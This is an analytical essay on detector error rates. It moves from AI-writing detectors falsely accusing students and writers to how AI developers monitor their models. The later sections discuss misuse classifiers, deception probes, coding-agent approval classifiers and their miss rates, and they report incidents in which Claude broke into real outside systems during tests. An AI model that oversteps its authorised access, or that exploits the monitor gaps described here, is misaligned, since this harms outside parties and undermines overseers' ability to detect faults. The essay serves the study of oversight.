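Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 student misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

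These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, about 600 concerned something else. If AI was involved in half of the confirmed breaches, there could have been at most about 1,200 breaches, or 20% of referrals. ACU would then have dismissed 25% of referrals and confirmed 20%, leaving more than half with some other outcome. Perhaps the documents do overstate the total, or many AI referrals ended in a finding of some other breach. Nobody outside the university can calculate how many students it wrongly accused, and it declined to say.

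Australian Catholic University took six months to clear a nursing student named Madeleine of using AI, and meanwhile her transcript said "results withheld". She believes this helped cost her a graduate job, which is plausible but unproven. A paramedic student received a report that labelled 84% of his essay as AI. He sent the university dozens of pages of evidence, and when he asked for more of the university's evidence, it sent him a copy of his essay without the report's highlighting.

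The university's account of how staff used the detector also conflicts with the documents. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff to treat Turnitin's indicator with caution and to include supporting evidence. ACU says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, but emails and documents seen by Bergin's news organisation, the ABC, indicate that staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025.

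### What an investigation does to a student

The University of Technology Sydney's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) reports on a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities. The 22 who had faced a misconduct investigation answered questions about how they had felt at the time. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety, a level that only about 2% of the general population reaches. Half reported severe depression symptoms, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress.

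The study covers all kinds of misconduct and doesn't separate innocent students from guilty ones. It also relies on 22 people's memories of a bad time, and the students who suffered most may have been more willing to answer. The researchers are confident that the allegations caused most of the distress. That seems likely for scores this extreme, though some students may have been struggling before anyone accused them.

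Delay made the harm worse. One student whose case took about six weeks felt unable to function and moved back home. A late accusation is also harder to answer, because the student may have deleted notes or forgotten why they chose a particular source. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, describes a student who learned of an allegation four months after submitting the essay, in the middle of the next semester.

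### Writers and musicians

A student at least gets a hearing. Writers may face an accusation from a client, a newspaper or a stranger, with no agreed way to answer it. NPR, Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describe these cases:

| Person | What the detector reported | The person's account |
|---|---|---|
| Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter | Several tools flagged a writing sample | She wrote all of it |
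| Zvezdelina Stankova, a mathematician at Berkeley | Pangram rated an opinion piece 33% AI-generated | AI only helped to edit it |
| The provost of Dartmouth College | A detector flagged some of his published writing | An AI helped with the writing but didn't replace his judgement |
| Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing | Pangram flagged almost all of his winning story | The story is entirely his own work |

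At Dartmouth and Berkeley, the tools correctly flagged AI use. People disagreed about whether that kind of help was acceptable, and Palmer reports that academics have no consensus. The provost resigned in October 2026, the day after an internal committee found that he had undermined the college's culture of integrity. Reed Albergotti, the editor who first reported a flag on the provost's work, wrote that he had hoped for "smart questions" and regretted the outcome.

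In McGraw's case, the client confirmed she had screened the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Outsiders cannot determine whether she is right, or whether she wrote the sample without AI, as she says.

The Caine Prize case depends on how well an advertised error rate applies to one story. Pangram says that it wrongly identifies AI use in 1 of 24,000 cases. If AI wrote 1% of the prize entries and Pangram's TPR is 90%, more than 99% of its flags would be correct if the advertised rate holds for this kind of fiction, but only 48% would be correct if the FPR is 1%. The Week mentions no other evidence against Kundizeza except a critic's view that the story has the personality of a chatbot, and Pangram may have flagged the story for the same style that the critic noticed.

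Some false flags against musicians are certain, but the resulting harm isn't well documented. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that several detectors, including those of SubmitHub and ACRCloud, have flagged human-made songs as AI-generated, including electronic tracks from the 1980s that generative AI could not have made. Boisvert calls the effect on independent music "catastrophic", but gives no error rates and names no artist who lost income or had a song removed because of a false flag. Musicians still face a real risk if they depend on platforms that ban AI music, as Bandcamp has done since June 2026.

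### How people write when they expect a check

McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain sentence structures, and sometimes leaves out a comma, hoping to look human. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted by The Week, runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to avoid being flagged. Bassett and colleagues expect that students will also change how they write, avoiding words on published lists of AI phrases and choosing safe, rigid structures.

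It isn't clear how common defensive writing is. MIT's committee on AI in teaching heard that students fear wrongful accusations, and the British survey Do cites found the same fear. This fear gives students a motive to write defensively, but the findings don't measure how many have changed how they write.

Writing more simply can make a false flag more likely. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the words in American pupils' essays, the older detectors flagged far more of them. A student can't know which writing habits a particular detector flags without testing the essay on it.

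Checking work in advance changes the detector's error rates. Let a be the share of honest writers who check their work with the same detector and rewrite it until it passes, and let b be the share of AI users who do so. The FPR falls to FPR × (1 − a) and the TPR to TPR × (1 − b), so the likelihood ratio changes by a factor of

(1 − b) / (1 − a)

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 90%. If 20% of honest writers and 60% of AI users check their essays first and rewrite whatever is flagged, the false positive rate falls to 0.8% and the true positive rate to 36%. When 10% of essays are AI-written, the share of flags that are correct drops from 91% to 83%. The chance that an unflagged essay is AI-written rises from 1.1% to 6.7%, because most AI-written essays now pass. If honest writers checked more often than AI users, flags would become more reliable,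 but honest writers would have to rewrite good sentences to avoid being flagged.

Defensive writing also makes false positive rates measured on essays from before ChatGPT a poorer guide to what students write now.

Other people protect themselves by recording how they work. One of Mills's students praised Grammarly Authorship, which tracks how a document is written, and Turnitin sells software that plays back a student's drafts and typing patterns. Such records can help an honest student, but they are getting easier to fake. Bassett and colleagues note that AI agents can now draft and revise a document over time. They also worry that students will stop experimenting in their drafts if they know staff may read them.

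### Where institutions stand in 2026

Several American universities dropped Turnitin's detector within months of its release. In September 2023, Oregon State University announced a decision similar to Vanderbilt's (*Turnitin AI Detection Disabled*, 2023). Baylor University said it would let the feature lapse that December because of doubts about its accuracy (*Turnitin AI Expiration*). These decisions concerned the tools of 2023, and the best current ones raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary English text.

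A more recent MIT report (2026) still advises against relying on detectors, but only partly because of concerns about accuracy. The committee accepts that some tools are reasonably accurate on text that AI wrote entirely, but it expects them to miss AI help with an outline or a single section. It also fears an arms race with "humanizer" software that disguises AI text. Instructors told the committee that policing AI use was damaging their relationships with students. The report repeats the warning about non-native writers, though the evidence for it is much weaker for current commercial products than it was in 2023.

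MIT hasn't ruled out detectors completely, but its discipline committee doesn't accept a detector's output as sufficient on its own. The report calls on the university to clarify what other evidence a case needs. Turnitin similarly says on its website that a result should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and recommends further scrutiny and human judgement. On this view, a flag is a reason to talk to the student, though the ACU cases suggest that a vendor's warning doesn't ensure that the conversation takes place.

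Other colleges are adopting detectors. Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, says that in her experience colleges increasingly connect Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to submit their work. Pangram can then scan every submission automatically, including work by students no teacher suspected.

Book publishers are also adding strict AI clauses to contracts and using the detector Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 after they doubled to more than 2,000 a month. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. In his view,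 a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation". That spares the writer a public scandal, but the writer may never learn that the work was flagged and so be unable to dispute it.

### What a fair procedure could look like

Students should know about the detector before they write. Eaton, quoted in University Affairs' *Focusing on GenAI detection is a no-win approach for instructors*, argues that students could appeal a case based on an undisclosed tool and would probably win. For the same reason, Bassett and colleagues want the assignment's written instructions to include any requirement to keep drafts. The rules also have to specify which kinds of AI help are allowed.

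After a detector flags an essay, the most useful evidence doesn't depend on the detector or the teacher's sense of style. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (Kumar, 2026), a professor recalls a student who sent him a ChatGPT log to prove that they had written the first draft themselves. The conversation in the log had begun only after he confronted the student. MIT gives the example of a version history in which an assignment that normally takes hours appears within minutes. Invented references are a simpler case, because submitting them is misconduct no matter who or what wrote the essay.

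Innocent-looking records deserve less weight because a student can type out an essay he didn't write. One of Mills's students showed her a document history of him doing this with an essay that was clearly not his own. He admitted using AI only when he realised that he wouldn't get credit and that the college would run a detector on his work if he appealed. Without the detector, he might have kept denying it.

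A conversation about the essay can be part of the assessment, which makes it less threatening than an interrogation. Bassett and colleagues would let a teacher fail a student who refuses to discuss the work, because the teacher then can't tell what the student has learned. Once a formal investigation begins, they think the student should have a right to silence. Mills asks students who can't discuss their writing to redo it. Asking for a rewrite by mistake does less harm than punishing a student by mistake, so it requires less certainty.

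There isn't much evidence on how well these procedures work. In Mills's anonymous survey at the end of the semester, no student opposed detection, even after so many wrong or doubtful flags. But they knew she had chosen to use it, and some may not have trusted the anonymity. In the Australian misconduct study, some students said the process had taught them to cite sources properly, while those who found it punitive felt worse. The researchers recommend shorter investigations and access to counselling. Neither source compares procedures, so neither can show how many false findings a better one would prevent.

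Mills expected that teaching in person would give her "more of a basis to judge", because she would see her students write in class. A college could also use supervised writing to measure how often its detector falsely flags its own students' work, since any flag on an essay typed under supervision is false. A detector that flags none of 300 such essays probably has an FPR below 1% on that kind of writing, but its FPR could be different on homework, which is usually longer and more polished.

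## Alarms in the monitoring of AI systems

AI developers also run detectors on their own products. They screen chatbot conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and for signs that a user is in distress. They also check the actions of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. The targets of these monitors are usually much rarer than AI-written essays, so an FPR that would be excellent in a school can produce far more flags than anyone can review.

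### One hundred million conversations

Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a week, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A fast classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% checks all of them. A more careful classifier, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, then checks whatever the fast one flagged. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
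|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the fast classifier | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

The careful classifier removes 99% of the false alarms but misses 90 harmful conversations. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless conversations that the fast classifier had flagged, about 20,000 false alarms would remain and only 4% of the final flags would be correct.

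The two classifiers together miss 190 harmful conversations, or about 1 in 526,000 of those left unflagged. If staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding even one harmful conversation. The developer therefore can't realistically measure the classifiers' miss rate by sampling ordinary traffic, and without the miss rate it can't work out the base rate.

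### How reviewers' time sets the threshold

If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, the 1,810 final flags take about 150 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs. Without the careful classifier, the review would take about 210 people.

Now suppose the team has time for only 1,000 flags a week. The careful classifier could run at any of three thresholds, with these invented error rates:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags to review |
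|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.3% | 675 | 300 | 975 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.05% | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The team should use a threshold of 0.7, which would let it see about 675 harmful conversations. If it kept the threshold at 0.5 and reviewed a random 1,000 of the flags, it would see only about 450.

If traffic doubles and the team stays the same size, the threshold has to rise to 0.9. The share of harmful conversations that reach a reviewer then falls from 67.5% to 45%, even though the classifiers are no worse.

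The threshold that fits the team's capacity may not best balance false alarms against missed harmful conversations. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 would add 835 reviews and find 135 more harmful conversations, which is about half an hour of work for each additional one. If the harm is serious, the developer should hire more reviewers.

### Misuse classifiers and deception probes

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most misuse in a test set while keeping false positives under several caps. One cap allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn chats. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate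 by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions. The new system starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads numbers computed inside Claude as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The probe can flag this much traffic because users don't notice when their conversation gets a second check.

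Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% overstates the new design's improvement. Their own version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate design refused 0.036%. The 0.38% was also measured per conversation and the 0.05% per query. The largest gain was in computation, which fell to 3.5% of what the older system used.

The refusal rate also differs slightly from the FPR because some refusals are correct. 100 million queries would lead to 50,000 refusals. If 1 in 100,000 queries were dangerous, at most 1,000 of those refusals (2%) would be correct. The false refusals may also fall mostly on particular people. Before combining the probe with the larger classifier, Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

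A monitor that scores an answer as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm, as does someone who tests an essay passage by passage. One stray high score could block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that it reacts to sustained evidence.

They also found that the probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. That helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier works well. But they measured the correlation on attempts at misuse, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations.

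Researchers have also built probes to detect deception by the model itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. At that threshold, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. On the 100 million conversations, a 1% FPR would mean a million false alarms. If 1 in 100,000 conversations involved deception, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. The probe could still be useful as a first check, but the researchers considered its performance insufficient as a robust defence.

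### Conversations about a mental-health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the few published estimates of how common a monitor's targets are:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

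For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Even the rarest category is ten times as common per message as the harmful conversations in the worked example. Of 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people.

OpenAI describes these estimates as initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. The Rogan-Gladen correction shows why. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% flags 0.014% of messages. The corrected share is 0.01% if its FPR is 0.005%, but only 0.004% if its FPR is 0.01%. It would take a very large test to distinguish those two FPRs, because they would produce only about five and ten false flags on 100,000 harmless messages.

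Estimates for users are even more sensitive to false alarms, because each user sends many messages. At an FPR of 0.01% per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 1% chance of at least one false flag. That is 14 times the estimated share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, so if everyone with at least one flag were counted, nearly all of them would be false alarms. Judging messages one at a time also misses some cases, because signs of risk can be spread over several messages, as OpenAI notes elsewhere.

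OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens after a flag. ChatGPT now moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. If a false alarm does no more than that, it does the user very little harm compared with a missed crisis.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

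Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. If 1 in 1,000 requested actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The same commands also went to the classifier behind "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions so that users don't have to. The published totals give this breakdown:

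| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

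Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation and the low-prevalence effect both predict this decline, and the experiment can't separate them. Testers who saw more prompts may also have differed from those who saw fewer. None of the testers were protecting their own code, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier is better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers rejected.

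Many users bypass the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In those cases, the classifier adds a check where there would otherwise be none.

#### The classifier's own errors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as another two-stage system. Reading a file or editing one inside the project needs no check. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it says yes, the same model looks again and reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version:

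| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning about the flagged actions removed 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate probably means 9 of the 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

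If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, about 17% of the blocks would be correct at these rates. That may be good enough, because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Because false alarms cause little disruption, they are easy to mistake for successes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms could account for almost all of Gusto's figure.

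Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is among all sessions. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

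The classifier did far worse in a test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The researchers varied how specific and how risky the user's request was, and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

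In that test, 55% of the blocked actions deserved to be blocked, compared with 56% of all the actions, so a block was no evidence that an action deserved it. Some of the misses may not be due to the classifier, since edits inside a project never reach it. The test also concentrated on how much the user had authorised, which is the hardest question for the classifier, so the test's error rates don't apply to ordinary work. The 89% came from the experiment with clearly dangerous commands and doesn't apply to vague requests.

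### What a quiet monitor tells outsiders

Developers also use monitors to argue that their models are safe. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If monitors rarely find signs of misalignment, the developer may conclude that it is rare, but that conclusion depends on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault. If monitoring would reveal the fault 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 1.1%. If monitoring would reveal the fault only 30% of the time, the chance is still 7.2%.

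Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models and tests those monitors. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company called the overall risk low, up from very low in February.

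In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a more capable model comes out, their main reason for agreeing will be weaker, and the case for low risk will depend more on monitoring.

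METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw an internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

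An evaluator can get more access without the public getting more evidence. METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that these redactions existed and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement of material they can't see.

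#### A search for known incidents

One large search shows how hard it is to establish a miss rate even with full access. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which came to light only when staff were gathering material for METR.

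According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, then had Claude review them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence of a low miss rate. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them and could design the scan with them in mind. Claude would never have reviewed an incident that left no visible sign of internet access.

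Gaps in coverage can matter more than a classifier's errors. The first search missed an incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The absence of alarms from those filters is not evidence of what the exchanges contained.

### How far the comparison with consumer tools goes

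A developer can learn much more from one confirmed case than a teacher can. If a student admits to using AI, her teacher learns little about her classmates. But all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but had been given it by mistake. Any one of them was a reason to check every other test with that setup. Phishing falls between the two, since one correct report can expose a whole campaign.

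A monitor that misses most individual cases may still reveal a fault in the model. If the fault shows up in ten conversations and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, assuming the misses are independent. But a monitor that classifies the fault as harmless once may do so every time. Some harms are also serious enough that the developer can't wait for a second case.

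False alarms can also be less of a burden for developers. A flag that only sends a transcript to a reviewer takes a few minutes to check, without anyone being accused. But some AI monitoring affects users directly. When a misuse classifier blocks a chemist's legitimate question, the chemist goes without an answer and may have no way to appeal, like a person whose genuine email ends up in a spam folder.

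The base rate of unsafe behavior in an AI system is at least as uncertain as the base rate of AI-written text is for consumer tools. A school can check a detector against essays written before ChatGPT, but a developer has no earlier period when its new model was known to be safe. The developer can plant test cases to measure how many the monitor misses, though real cases may look different.

Human reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of harmful conversations when few of the flags are correct. In the worked example, about 1% of the fast classifier's flags are correct, compared with nearly half of those the careful classifier also flags. In the baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets when targets were about as rare as in the first case, and 7% when they were about as common as in the second. At those rates, reviewers would find 630 of the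 900 harmful conversations flagged by the fast classifier alone, but about 750 of the 810 flagged by both. Reading a transcript is very different from searching an image for a weapon, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But if the effect is anywhere near that large, reviewers would find more harmful conversations with the careful classifier, even though it discards 90 of them, and they would have 98% fewer flags to read.
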